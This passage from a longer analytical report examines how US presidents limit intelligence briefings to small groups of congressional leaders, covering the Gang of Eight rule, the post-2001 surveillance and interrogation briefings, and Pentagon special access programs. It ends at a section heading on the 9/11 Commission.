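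A president who takes the third route and doesn't tell the eight in advance apparently can't tell only them afterwards and must inform both full committees. This gives a president who values secrecy a reason to tell the eight in advance, though a weak one if he also believes he can delay notice for as long as he likes.

The definition of covert action excludes "traditional military activities", so the Gang of Eight rule does not cover them. Advance notice is not typical for sensitive military operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). Congress has complained that the military stretches the category "operational preparation of the environment" in a way that keeps operations from the intelligence committees. Practice varies even within one administration. In 2026 the administration told the Gang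 of Eight in advance about an attack on Iran but not about the January raid in Venezuela, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack*.

### What the eight can do without a veto

The eight cannot stop a covert action by refusing consent. Senator Howard Baker insisted on this limit when the Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976, and at his urging Congress wrote it into the 1980 act.

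Members of the Gang of Eight can object, and a president who needs their votes has to think carefully before going ahead anyway. Peter Hoekstra, then the senior Republican on the House committee, said in 2009 that he had complained to President George W. Bush at least once and got a policy changed. He had no patience with members who said they could do nothing. Pressure also worked under President Carter, when the White House imposed a "presidential embargo" on further briefings about a covert program in Nicaragua. Edward Boland, who chaired the House committee, wrote a furious letter, and the CIA director had the embargo lifted.

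The eight can also try to block funding, though this is slower. The CIA usually starts a covert action with money from a contingency reserve, which it can spend without asking Congress again. The reserve generally needs refilling each year, and agencies may not spend money on an intelligence activity for which Congress has denied funds. But the eight can't pass a budget alone, and the Congressional Research Service points out that persuading colleagues would involve informing the committees about the operation. Funding therefore gives the eight some influence over a program that runs for years, but almost none over a one-night raid.

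It is unclear whether the eight may tell their committees what they learn. The statute does not seem to forbid it. Walter Huddleston, who managed the 1980 bill on the Senate floor, said the committees would be told "at such time the eight leaders determine is appropriate". He expected the committees to write procedures for this, but their rules do not appear to contain any. Members who attended such briefings say that, in practice, the executive has set the terms.

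### How the Gang of Four differs

The Gang of Four consists of the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees. Officials brief these four on sensitive intelligence work other than covert action, mostly intelligence collection. Briefings on a language model that sorts intercepted phone calls would normally go to this group, because the model gathers or analyzes information and does not itself influence events abroad.

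The practice is older than the intelligence committees and rests on custom. No statute or committee rule provides for it, so the president does not have to give written reasons or meet a 180-day deadline. Officials rely on a general clause that makes the duty to inform the committees subject to "due regard" for protecting sources and methods. Some critics say this clause isn't enough to make the practice lawful. The division between the two groups is also not strict, since officials sometimes brief all eight on matters that are not covert actions.

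The four have occasionally decided for themselves who else should know. Bayh recalled that he and Barry Goldwater, the committee's senior Republican, kept a couple of restricted matters to themselves and told the whole committee about a couple of others. At his confirmation as CIA director, Leon Panetta said he would try to agree with the committee leaders on when to tell the full committees about restricted matters, but this personal commitment did not bind his successors.

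### The case for telling only eight

Supporters of the rule argue that presidents may not notify Congress at all if they think too many members would be told. Carter told nobody in Congress in 1980, and a law that always required notice to two full committees might lead presidents to claim more often that they could not risk it. Telling eight members in advance gives them a chance to affect the plan, which is lost if 40 members hear about it afterwards and can only investigate.

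Advance notice can also help the president. William Colby, a former CIA director, told the Senate committee in 1980 that discussing plans with Congress gave the executive a sense of how Congress would react and helped avoid "clamorous repudiation" later. Stansfield Turner, Carter's CIA director, said the committees' reviews had changed how the agency carried out covert actions and called their influence "absolutely" beneficial. Both men were talking about whole committees, so their evidence supports consulting Congress more than it supports notifying only eight members.

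The eight are also well placed to act on what they hear. Four lead their parties in Congress and four specialize in intelligence, and each group includes a Democrat and a Republican from each chamber. Critics argue that the eight can't act effectively because they can't speak freely to colleagues or staff. Supporters accept that restriction but answer that the eight can take a concern straight to the president and, if he ignores it, turn to legislation or the budget. They add that the most sensitive operations put lives at risk, and that the secrecy only has to last as long as the danger does.

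Angola offers some support for this case. In November 1985 Reagan signed a finding for nonlethal aid to the rebel group UNITA, and the White House insisted on telling only the eight. In March 1986 he approved lethal aid, and the full committees were notified. Within weeks Lee Hamilton, the House committee's chair, attacked the policy in a letter to *The Washington Post*. He then proposed to bar the aid until Congress had publicly debated and approved it, but the House rejected the proposal 229 to 186.

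Hamilton thought covert action should serve a policy the public already understands. A supporter of limited notification could object that no covert action can survive a floor debate, but this one was hardly secret by then, because UNITA's leader had come to Washington to lobby for weapons. If danger had determined how many people were notified, fewer would have been told of the lethal finding than of the nonlethal one.

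### Who knew about the bin Laden raid

On May 1, 2011, American commandos killed Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, at a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Panetta, by then the CIA director, called the raid a covert operation under Title 50. Congressional leaders had known about the compound for months without a leak.

The public evidence of who knew comes from several sources. Senators described their briefings in the Congressional Record's *Honoring the Members of the Military and Intelligence Community* (2011), and unnamed officials and aides gave further details in Fox News' *Top Lawmakers Kept in the Loop on UBL from Day One*. The Congressional Research Service's *Osama bin Laden's Death* collected other statements that week, and John Boehner told reporters about his own briefings three years later, according to The Washington Times (2014).

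| Leader | Position in May 2011 | What the accounts say | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dianne Feinstein | Chair, Senate Intelligence | First briefed in early December 2010 | Congressional Record |
| Saxby Chambliss | Vice chair, Senate Intelligence | Briefed regularly after replacing Kit Bond, who first heard alongside Feinstein | Congressional Record |
| Mike Rogers | Chair, House Intelligence | Briefed from early January 2011 | Fox News |
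| Harry Reid | Senate majority leader | Briefed on the plans; no date given | Congressional Research Service |
| John Boehner | Speaker of the House | Briefed several times before the raid | The Washington Times |
| Nancy Pelosi, Mitch McConnell, Dutch Ruppersberger | House minority leader; Senate minority leader; senior Democrat, House Intelligence | Covered by Rogers's statement that all eight were briefed, at different times | Congressional Research Service |

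The list was slightly longer than eight. Bond had known before he left the Senate, and Rogers's committee staff director attended briefings with him. A Senate aide said that Carl Levin, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, had been briefed too. In his own speech, Levin mentioned only a call from the defense secretary, which reached him at Detroit airport after the raid. It is also unclear when the eight received the written finding, a question the Congressional Research Service listed for Congress that week.

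Feinstein, who often criticized the government's inability to keep secrets, found the silence "very reassuring", but it is weak evidence that leaders are unusually discreet. If ten people had all known for five months, and each had the illustrative 0.5 percent yearly chance of leaking, the chance of a leak would have been about 2 percent. If each person had been ten times as likely to leak, it would have been 19 percent, so silence would still have been likely. A short list does lower the risk, because with 120 readers at the 0.5 percent rate, the chance would have been 22 percent.

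Leaks from within the administration seem to have caused more worry than leaks from Congress. The president gave the final order for the raid on the morning of April 29, according to a White House briefing in The Nation's *Full Text*. A press account quoted in emptywheel's *Did the Administration's Own Propensity for Leaks Crash the SEALs' Blackhawk* (2011) attributed the timing largely to a fear of leaks, because too many American officials had been briefed. The account did not specify how many of them, if any, worked in Congress. The best-documented disclosures came from the executive branch after the raid. A draft inspector general's report said that Panetta had exposed highly classified information to a film producer at a CIA event that June, according to POGO's *Intelligence Official Cited for “Unauthorized Disclosure” to Congress*. The draft also accused a senior Pentagon official of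 giving filmmakers the protected name of a special operations planner.

In 2014, the Obama administration exchanged five Taliban prisoners for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, a captured American soldier, without consulting any of the eight leaders. The White House said a leak might have led the Taliban to kill him. Boehner cited the 2011 bin Laden briefings as proof that leaders could keep a secret. But the administration had another possible reason not to consult them, as Reagan had over Iran. All the members of Congress it had briefed on the idea of a swap several years earlier had opposed it.

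## Small-group briefings on surveillance and interrogation after 2001

After September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush started two secret programs that ran for years, whereas the leaders who knew about the hunt for bin Laden had to keep that secret for about five months. Until 2006, Bush let only a few members of Congress be briefed on either program. In one, the NSA intercepted calls and emails without court orders, and in the other, the CIA interrogated prisoners by methods that included waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a prisoner's covered face so that he feels he is drowning.

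| | Surveillance | Interrogation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2001 | August 2002 (first waterboarding) |
| First members told | Four committee leaders, October 25, 2001 | Four committee leaders, September 2002 |
| Main press reports | December 2005 | May 2004 (waterboarding), November 2005 (secret prisons) |
| President's acknowledgment | December 17, 2005 | September 6, 2006 |
| First briefing of a full committee | May 17, 2006 | September 6, 2006 |

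### The surveillance program and Rockefeller's letter

Bush signed the first authorization for the surveillance program on October 4, 2001, and renewed it about every 45 days. He later acknowledged the part that covered international communications in which the NSA had reason to think one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an affiliated group. The same authorization let the NSA collect records of Americans' calls and emails in bulk, which the government did not admit until much later.

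USA Today's *Congress told 30 times about NSA programs* (2006) reports that Nancy Pelosi, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, asked the NSA for briefings on October 11 out of concern about the president's authority to wiretap. Two weeks later Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, and White House officials briefed her and the three other committee leaders. By June 2002 the group included two more senators, Daniel Inouye and Ted Stevens, according to a leaked NSA report quoted by EFF, a digital rights group. Hayden needed White House approval to add any member of Congress. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), a joint review by five agencies' inspectors general, counts about 49 NSA briefings to members and their staff by January 2007, only 17 of them before the press exposed the program.

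On July 17, 2003, Hayden briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, who had become the Senate committee's senior Democrat that January. Rockefeller handwrote a letter to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day. Media Matters (2006) reproduced part of the letter, in which he said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". Because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" what he had heard. UPI (2005) reported that he kept a sealed copy in the committee's secure offices and released it in December 2005, after the program became public. The journalist James Risen found no evidence that Cheney replied.

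Senator Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, had attended the same briefing and said he was "puzzled" by the letter, according to The Washington Times (2005). He said senators have many tools for influencing the executive, and "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". Cheney called it "a bit of a CYA letter" in The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’*, meaning that Rockefeller wrote it to protect himself. That may be partly true, but a senator who is not allowed to discuss his doubts with anyone has a good reason to put them in writing.

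### The leaders' meeting of March 2004

For the program's first year and a half, one lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, John Yoo, did all the department's legal analysis of it. The White House kept the program secret even from the head of his office. After Yoo left in May 2003, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith reviewed his work and found that he had not accurately described some of the NSA's activities. He had also argued that the surveillance law did not apply in wartime, without mentioning a clause that allowed warrantless wiretaps for only 15 days after a declaration of war.

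By March 2004 the Justice Department would no longer certify the whole surveillance program as lawful. Attorney General John Ashcroft was in intensive care, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to sign the renewal due on March 11. On the afternoon of March 10, Bush had Cheney call the Gang of Eight to the White House to tell them about the impasse, without inviting anyone from the Justice Department.

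Participants still disagree about what the eight said. White House Counsel Alberto Gonzales said their consensus was to continue the program. Pelosi, Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, the Senate Democratic leader, denied there was any consensus, and Pelosi's office said she had made her disagreement clear. The inspectors general had Gonzales's handwritten notes but did not interview the congressional leaders, because that was outside the scope of their review.

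Officials disagreed about which program the meeting covered. Gonzales told the Senate in 2007 that it concerned "other intelligence activities", not the surveillance that Bush had acknowledged. But a 2006 memo from John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, listed it as a briefing on the acknowledged program, according to Shakir (2007). The inspectors general concluded that Gonzales had not meant to mislead Congress but that his testimony was confusing and inaccurate.

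That evening Gonzales and the White House chief of staff went to Ashcroft's hospital room with the renewal, and Ashcroft refused to sign. Bush renewed the program the next morning with Gonzales's certification instead. Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, each drafted a resignation letter. On March 17 Bush agreed to change or stop the activities the Justice Department considered unlawful. The meeting with the eight had no known effect on the program. The officials who forced the change had read the legal memos and could embarrass the president by resigning.

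The joint review attributed much of this to how few people had access. It called the reliance on a single lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate" and found that the White House's controls on access had undermined the Justice Department's legal work. The flaws came to light when more lawyers were able to read the analysis. Secrecy also made the program less useful. CIA officials said that, relative to senior managers, too few of the analysts who could have used the intelligence had access.

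The White House was stricter with people who might check the NSA's surveillance program than with people who ran it. Hayden explained the program to 80 or 90 NSA employees in October 2001, and by June 2002 more than 500 people had clearance. Yet the White House turned down Ashcroft's request to clear his deputy and chief of staff. It also refused to show the NSA's general counsel the legal opinion behind the program. Instead, Cheney's lawyer read him a few paragraphs over a secure telephone, according to emptywheel's *Working Thread NSA IG Report* (2013).

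### The interrogation briefings and Harman's letter

In August 2002 the CIA waterboarded Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner it believed was a senior al-Qaeda figure, at least 83 times. In September it briefed the leaders of the House intelligence committee, Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi, and then their Senate counterparts, Bob Graham and Richard Shelby.

Nobody outside those briefings can be sure what the CIA said in them. Pelosi said in 2009 that the briefers had told her waterboarding was not in use, which would have been false. Goss said the members had understood that the CIA was going to use the techniques. A list the CIA sent to Congress that May supported Goss's account, but Leon Panetta, the agency's director, warned that the list might not be accurate. Graham, who was known for recording his daily activities in notebooks, checked them against four dates on which the CIA said it had briefed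 him. He found that there had been no briefing on three of those dates, and the agency conceded this.

Jane Harman succeeded Pelosi as the House committee's senior Democrat in early 2003. On February 5, Scott Muller, the CIA's general counsel, briefed her and Goss on the techniques and told them the agency planned to destroy videotape of Abu Zubaydah. Harman wrote to Muller five days later (Office of Congresswoman Jane Harman, 2008). She accepted that lawyers had reviewed the techniques, but asked who had reviewed the policy and whether the president had approved it. She also urged the CIA to keep the tape because it would be "the best proof that the written record is accurate".

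In his reply of February 28, Muller said it would be "fair to assume" that the executive branch had addressed policy as well as law. He did not mention the tape. ABA Journal's *Congresswoman Releases Letter Opposing Videotape Destruction* noted that the CIA destroyed its recordings in 2005, two years after Harman's warning. Harman said that, as far as she knew, nobody told the committee. She did not feel free to mention the subject publicly until Hayden, by then director of the CIA, disclosed the destruction in December 2007.

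Harman did more than most members who attended these briefings, but it made no difference. She kept asking for the Justice Department's legal opinions on interrogation but never received them. In October 2005 she introduced a bill to ban torture and cruel treatment of anyone in American custody, which she could do without revealing anything classified.

### The Senate study of 2014

Members outside the small group also tried to find out what the CIA was doing. Wyden (2014), in *SSCI Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program*, recalled joining Rockefeller in the spring of 2005 to call for a committee investigation. The Senate committee voted for one in 2009. According to Feinstein (2014), in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*, the full study took five and a half years and runs to 6,700 pages. Committee staff compared what officials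 had told Congress with more than six million pages of CIA records.

The study found that the CIA had given the committee's leaders inaccurate information. In 2002 the agency did not answer Graham's requests for more detail, and officials noted among themselves that he would soon leave the committee. Until September 6, 2006, the day Bush acknowledged the program, the agency told no members except the two leaders about the interrogations. By then, 117 of the 119 prisoners the study identified had entered CIA custody.

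According to the study, the full committee's briefings, which began that September, were also inaccurate about how interrogators applied the techniques and what prisoners had revealed. An appendix compares Hayden's April 2007 testimony with the CIA's records, point by point. The committee could show what was wrong with the briefings only after its staff had read those records. If none of them can see the files, fifteen senators are little more likely than two to catch a false statement in a briefing.

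The CIA rejected much of this. It had sent the committee its comments in June 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Perspectives on the Senate Select Committee* (2015). John Brennan, the CIA's director, admitted the agency had made mistakes but told Time the study was "incomplete and selective". He said the interrogations had produced intelligence that saved lives and denied that the agency had systematically and intentionally misled anyone. The agency said nobody could know whether gentler methods would have produced the same intelligence.

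Six of the committee's Republicans also dissented. In *Minority Views*, Chambliss, Burr and colleagues criticized the study but said they had not investigated separately. They also said Brennan had privately called the study a "prosecutor's brief", according to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014). The investigators interviewed no CIA officers, partly because a criminal investigation was under way, so the officers could not explain what they had meant at the time. This weakens the study as evidence of intent, but much less as evidence that particular statements did not match the records.

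Six former CIA leaders, including Hayden and Goss, gave a stronger defense in *The Wall Street Journal*. They wrote that the agency had briefed Congress about 30 times and held nothing back, and that the president had ordered the initial restriction. They said members' reactions had ranged from approval to no objection.

### What the leaders could not find out

Harman complained to Bush in January 2006 that members at such briefings "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel", or talk to colleagues, as the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* recounts. Both programs give reason to think each restriction did harm.

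Without notes, members could not prove what officials had told them or be sure of it themselves. Graham's notebooks recorded only where he had been, but that was enough to correct the CIA's list. Even Harman, who had written a letter, seems to have forgotten part of the exchange. In December 2007 she said that the CIA had never responded, according to *Rep. Harman Calls on Her Letter to CIA to Be Declassified*, from the Office of Nancy Pelosi, but a month later she released Muller's reply. The argument against notes is that they can leak. Keeping them in a safe in the agency's own building would remove most of that risk, and Rockefeller's sealed letter stayed secret for more than two years.

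Counsel and technical staff might have helped even more. Hayden told the inspectors general that he did more than "flip through slides" and that his briefings lasted as long as members had questions, but a member with no legal or technical training may not know what to ask. According to the Congressional Research Service, Silvestre Reyes, a later chairman of the House committee, said that he could not bring lawyers or subject experts to restricted briefings under Bush, which left the committee "at a huge disadvantage". Even so, a lawyer would have been of limited use without the documents. Yoo's errors were in his memos, which the White House would not show even to the NSA's own lawyers.

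Vicki Divoll, a former general counsel of the Senate committee, argued in *Congress's Torture Bubble* (2009) that briefing only the four committee leaders was unlawful because no statute provides for it. Two years later, in *The "Full Access Doctrine"*, she argued that the Constitution entitles Congress to national security information. Kathleen Clark, the legal scholar who found that members leak more than staff do, has argued that members should be able to consult the committees' cleared lawyers. Her proposal is easier to carry out than Divoll's because it would give access to only a few more people, who already hold clearances.

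Some members of the small group suspected that they were told little. Senator Arlen Specter, who had belonged to the Gang of Eight in the mid-1990s, said he didn't think administrations told the eight very much. Peter Hoekstra, who became the House committee's Republican chairman in 2004, generally defended restricted briefings. But in May 2006 he complained to Bush about alleged intelligence activities that nobody had reported to his committee, and wrote that Congress should not have to play "Twenty Questions" to get information.

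### What they knew and could not act on

Rockefeller struggled with the surveillance program partly because he knew too little about it, but Harman knew what she wanted the CIA to do. She had learned of the plan to destroy the tape more than two years before the agency carried it out. If she could have told her committee, its members might have written a joint letter, demanded the tape or threatened the CIA's budget. Instead she made her request alone and in secret, and the CIA could ignore it without consequence.

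No statute seems to have stopped the leaders from telling their colleagues. Cumming (2006) pointed out in *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence* that both committees' rules gave every member access to all "papers" and other material the committee received, but a spoken briefing without notes produces no papers. The executive branch told the leaders to keep quiet, and they did. Roberts had a point that senators are not helpless, since the two parties' leaders could have challenged that instruction together. But a leader who defied it alone would have risked losing further briefings and perhaps facing a leak investigation.

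Bush said that members had been able to express approval or disapproval of the surveillance, but two who had raised concerns said they had no such opportunity. Hayden told the inspectors general that nobody in Congress had ever suggested that the NSA should stop. Rockefeller's letter doesn't contradict Hayden, because it asks for help in judging the program, not for an end to it. Congress has no power to veto intelligence work, so the real complaint is that the executive could treat a member's silence as agreement.

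Officials used the briefings in this way. Gonzales reported a consensus, which three of the eight leaders denied. According to the Senate study, Hayden told foreign ambassadors that every committee member was fully briefed on the interrogations and that this was "America's program". Several senators had written to him with criticisms. In May 2006 a senior Republican aide described a benefit of briefing more members on the surveillance: "When they know about it, they are obligated to be quiet." Democracy Now!'s *Bush Admin To Brief Lawmakers on NSA* (2006) quoted the remark from the *Los Angeles Times*.

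Defenders respond that some members approved the programs in private and attacked them only when the programs became unpopular. That may well be true of someone in the group, since few politicians in the anxious months after September 11 wanted to be responsible for stopping a counterterrorism program. But the restrictions make the accusation impossible to check, and they hurt members who had objected as much as members who had not.

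### Whether the limited briefings were legal

The Gang of Eight rule applies only to covert action, so the legality of the briefings depends largely on whether the programs qualified, and senior officials disagreed about that.

| Official | Surveillance | Interrogation |
|---|---|---|
| Dennis Blair, director of national intelligence | Not covert action | Not covert action |
| Leon Panetta, CIA director from 2009 | Not covert action | Did not say |
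| Michael Hayden, CIA director until 2009 | No statement cited | "Began life as a covert action" |

Secrecy News collected these statements in 2009 and noted that Blair and Panetta had answered before having access to the classified facts. Still, nobody in the table called the surveillance a covert action. The legal definition of covert action excludes activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence, which is plainly the purpose of intercepting calls. Cumming concluded that limiting notice of the surveillance to the eight appeared inconsistent with the law.

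He also described two defenses the executive could offer. One was that committee leaders had accepted such limits for years, but Specter answered that a long-standing practice does not excuse breaking a statute. The stronger defense was the "due regard" clause on sources and methods. Congress had explained in 1980 that the clause might justify withholding "certain sensitive aspects" of a program in extremely rare cases, but Cumming observed that this did not explicitly cover hiding a program's existence.

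The interrogation program is harder to classify. It was also meant to gather intelligence, but it resembled covert action because the CIA ran secret prisons in foreign countries and hid the American role. In September 2001, Bush signed a secret order authorizing the agency to capture and detain terrorists. According to the Senate study, the order did not mention interrogation.

Even if both programs were covert actions, the first briefings would not have followed the Gang of Eight rule, because officials told only four members, and not until some weeks after each program had begun. Officials should then have told the full committees "in a timely fashion", and a four-year delay does not fit any ordinary reading of that phrase.

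### How long the programs stayed secret

The surveillance program stayed out of the press for four years and two months. *The New York Times* exposed it on December 16, 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the White House's request. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, later said he was one of the newspaper's sources. No public evidence suggests that any of the members of Congress whom the NSA had briefed leaked the program.

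Telling only a few members of Congress probably did little to keep that secret, because so many officials knew it. If the 500 people with clearance by mid-2002 had an even chance of exposing the program over those years, adding eight members of Congress who were equally likely to leak would have raised the chance from 50 percent to 50.6 percent. Adding 120 members and staff would have raised it to about 58 percent. That is a meaningful increase in risk, and it would be larger if members of Congress leaked more readily than NSA employees. But the number of insiders also kept growing, reaching 3,000 by January 2007.

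Waterboarding became public much sooner, in May 2004, when *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had used it on Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the September 11 attacks. *The Washington Post* revealed the network of secret prisons in November 2005, attributing its account to American and foreign officials. In April 2006 the CIA fired Mary McCarthy, who worked for its inspector general, over contacts with reporters, but her lawyer denied that she was the source for the prisons story. Again, no public evidence links the disclosures to the members who had attended briefings.

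Whether presidents overuse limited notification is hard to judge in general, because nobody publishes a count of restricted briefings. In these two cases, though, the restrictions continued long after the original secret became public. The full intelligence committees did not receive a briefing on the surveillance program until five months after Bush confirmed it on the radio. On interrogation, the Senate committee waited 28 months after newspapers reported the use of waterboarding. Some details were still worth protecting, including the names of the countries that hosted the prisons, but officials could have withheld those and briefed the committees on the rest.

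The administration gave in on surveillance when it needed votes, briefing both full committees the day before Hayden's confirmation hearing for CIA director. Roberts, who had scorned Rockefeller's letter, now said there was "no way we could fulfill our collective constitutional responsibilities" without the information. Senator Evan Bayh was less satisfied. "You never know what you don't know," said Bayh, who had not officially heard about the program until that day.

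Once Congress knew about the two programs, it treated them differently. In 2008 it passed a law that gave the government broader powers to intercept international communications than the acknowledged part of Bush's program had used. The same year it voted to restrict the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual, but Bush vetoed the bill. By then, the CIA had interrogated nearly all the prisoners the bill might have protected.

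## Special access programs and notice to committee leaders

The Gang of Eight rule covers one covert action at a time. Congress has written separate laws for secret programs that run for years, such as the development of a stealth aircraft. Most of these laws cover special access programs, which are classified programs that each have a closed list of people with access and stricter security than ordinary secret or top secret work. The laws require notice before a program starts, and most also require a 30-day wait. But for the Pentagon's most sensitive programs, the details can still be limited to a few committee leaders.

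### How a program gets its list of readers

Under Executive Order 13526, issued in December 2009, only the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, the secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and their principal deputies can normally create a special access program. Unless a statute requires the program, the official must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its classification level can't protect it. The order calls for a "reasonably small" number of people to have access but gives no figure. No later order appears to have replaced it.

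The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) sets out how these programs are approved. An office that wants a program has 45 days to submit a plan explaining what needs protection, why ordinary security is not enough, and when the protection should end. A working group from across the department reviews it. The deputy secretary must approve any program that protects something "new and novel", while the director of the department's central office for these programs can approve many of the others.

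The central office also keeps the list of readers and a record of what Congress receives, according to the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024). Someone already on the list must nominate a new reader, and an official must then approve them. For members of Congress and their staff, that official is the deputy secretary or the office's director. The department therefore controls its overseers' access, though its records could help settle disputes like the one over when the CIA briefed Bob Graham.

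### Waived programs and the number of people told

The government admits that an acknowledged special access program exists but keeps its details secret. The existence of an unacknowledged program is itself classified, and the Federation of American Scientists gives Timber Wind, a nuclear rocket project, as an example. A waived program is an unacknowledged one for which the defense secretary has decided that normal reporting to Congress would harm national security.

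Under section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the secretary must then give the information and the reasons for the waiver to the chair and senior minority member of each "defense committee". The Federation of American Scientists says eight members are told, which matches the leaders of the four full committees (armed services and appropriations in each chamber). But the statute also lists the two appropriations subcommittees on defense, which brings the number of posts to 12, though one person can hold two of them.

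The Pentagon's 2024 instruction also gives access to each committee's staff directors and one security manager. If each of the four full committees has two staff directors, 20 people can know about a waived program. For intelligence programs, the intelligence committees can add ten more. At an illustrative leak rate of 0.5 percent per person per year, going from eight people to 20 raises the yearly chance of a leak from 3.9 to 9.5 percent. The wider access also gives members staff who can hear the same secrets they do, which the Gang of Four lacked after 2001.

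All members of the responsible committees, well over 100 legislators, can see special access programs that are not waived. For each committee, the department may clear only one staff member from each party for the full set of these programs, and members' personal aides get no access.

Keeping the list of notified legislators short matters less for a large weapons program, because many engineers and factory workers already know about it. The F-117 stealth fighter first flew in 1981, and the Air Force did not acknowledge it until 1988, although reporters had written about a secret stealth fighter by then. An engineer's chance of leaking in a given year seems to be far below 0.5 percent, but the F-117 example can't show whether legislators would be as discreet.

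### What section 119 requires

Congress enacted section 119 in December 1987. It requires the defense secretary to report every March on each program's purpose, milestones, and past and expected costs. Another report, due each February, must justify any new program and identify similar existing ones. The secretary must also normally give 14 days' notice before changing a program's classification or making secret details public.

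A note in the official text lists the two annual reports as ending on December 31, 2021, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon still sends them. The note does not affect a rule Congress added in 1990, under which no special access program may begin until 30 days after the defense committees receive notice.

The waiver clause covers the contents of the reports and does not mention the 30-day rule. On a literal reading, the full committees should therefore hear about a waived program before it begins, even if only their leaders learn what it does. The 2024 instruction does not explain how the department reconciles that with keeping everyone else off the list.

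The instruction also applies the wait more narrowly than the statute seems to. The Pentagon arranges its programs in tiers, with broad "umbrellas" at the top and compartments and sub-compartments below them. The instruction treats a program at any tier as a special access program, but it mentions the 30-day wait only for new umbrellas, which it says will be rare. Most new secrets go into existing programs. The central office must tell the defense committees about changes to what a program protects, but the instruction does not require the office to wait before proceeding.

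### Lesser compartments and programs outside the Pentagon

The Pentagon also uses a lighter kind of compartment, known as "alternative compensatory control measures". A separate section of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*, has applied similar reporting rules to these since 2016. In 2021 Congress added a clause barring either the defense secretary or the director of national intelligence from taking any action that limits the defense committees' access to classified programs within their jurisdiction, including special access programs.

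That language is stronger than anything in the Gang of Eight statute, but it specifies no penalty and does not name the president. It also leaves the waiver provisions in place, so a defense secretary could argue that a waiver is still lawful.

Since 1993, most civilian departments have had to report their special access programs to Congress under section 3348 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. Section 3348a, *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*, became law on March 15, 2022, and covers any part of the federal government outside the Pentagon, the nuclear weapons agency, the intelligence agencies and the departments already subject to section 3348.

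Congress probably wrote section 3348a to stop a White House from avoiding notice by placing a program in an office that no other law covered. The section does not state this purpose, but its definition of a covered program includes one set up "at the direction of the President". In the Iran-Contra affair, White House staff had run part of a secret operation themselves.

On the same day in 2022, Congress also enacted *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*, a section of the U.S. Code that covers the intelligence agencies' compartments. The agencies must give notice of every new compartment and sub-compartment, which avoids the problem with the Pentagon's umbrellas. They must also brief the committees at least twice a year on each program's activities.

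| Programs | Who hears before the start | Delay or limit on spending | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon special access programs (section 119) | Defense committees | 30 days | Details only to chairs and senior minority members |
| Pentagon lesser compartments (119a) | Defense committees | 30 days, or notice within 10 days after an emergency start | Same as section 119 |
| Most civilian departments (3348) | Party leaders and the responsible committees | 30 days | Same committees still get the information |
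| Rest of government (3348a) | Four party leaders | 30 days, and no spending before a briefing | None |
| Intelligence agencies (3091a) | Intelligence and appropriations committees, and party leaders | No set delay, but no spending on new compartments before notice | None |

The four party leaders who receive notice under section 3348a can get a president's attention, but they may know nothing about the program's subject. Notice under a section 119 waiver has the opposite problem, because it goes to the committee specialists and leaves out the party leaders.

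### How program notice differs from notice of one operation

The eight leaders learn from a covert action finding what a president has decided to do, and the president can act the same day. The laws on special access programs give overseers more time and information. A committee that objects to a new Pentagon program has a month to ask questions before the program starts, and can cut its funding in later years. Yearly cost figures also let members compare what officials promised with what happened, which they could not do from a single briefing.

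As with covert action, Congress has no veto, and the program can start once the 30-day notice period ends. The waiting period suits secret programs that take years to build, but it would not have worked for the bin Laden raid, where officials needed to act quickly on intelligence that could go out of date.

Congress also has less control over spending when few members can see what the money is for. The Pentagon gives its budget justifications for waived programs only to the committee staff directors, so most members vote on the total without knowing what it contains.

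### The Navy's A-12

The A-12 was a stealth attack aircraft that General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas were developing for the Navy's carriers as a special access program. Their January 1988 contract capped the government's price at about $4.8 billion. On April 26, 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney presented the results of an aircraft review to Congress and supported going ahead with the A-12. Five weeks later, the companies told the Navy they would exceed the cap and miss the schedule. Cheney canceled the aircraft in January 1991.

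Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer who led the official inquiry, found that the companies' cost data had pointed to trouble well before Cheney spoke to Congress. A Pentagon cost analyst had forecast a large overrun, but her warning did not reach Cheney. Beach mainly blamed pressure on officials to report good news, which he called an "abiding cultural problem". The compartment made this worse by limiting how many specialists outside the program could check the figures.

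Secrecy between programs may also have contributed. The companies said the government had withheld from them what it had learned about building stealth aircraft in other secret projects. The courts never decided whether that was true, because the evidence involved state secrets. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the courts should leave both sides where they stood before the lawsuit, and the two sides did not settle until 2014.

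The A-12 is therefore only partial evidence against compartments, since some people on the list knew enough to raise the alarm. But the analyst worked for the department whose program she was criticizing, while a congressional employee with the same data could have taken it directly to the committee. An overseer who receives only the department's summary figures will repeat the department's mistakes. Section 119 was already in force when the Navy signed the contract, and the yearly cost reports it required did not prevent the surprise.

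### The 9/11 Commission on excessive compartments

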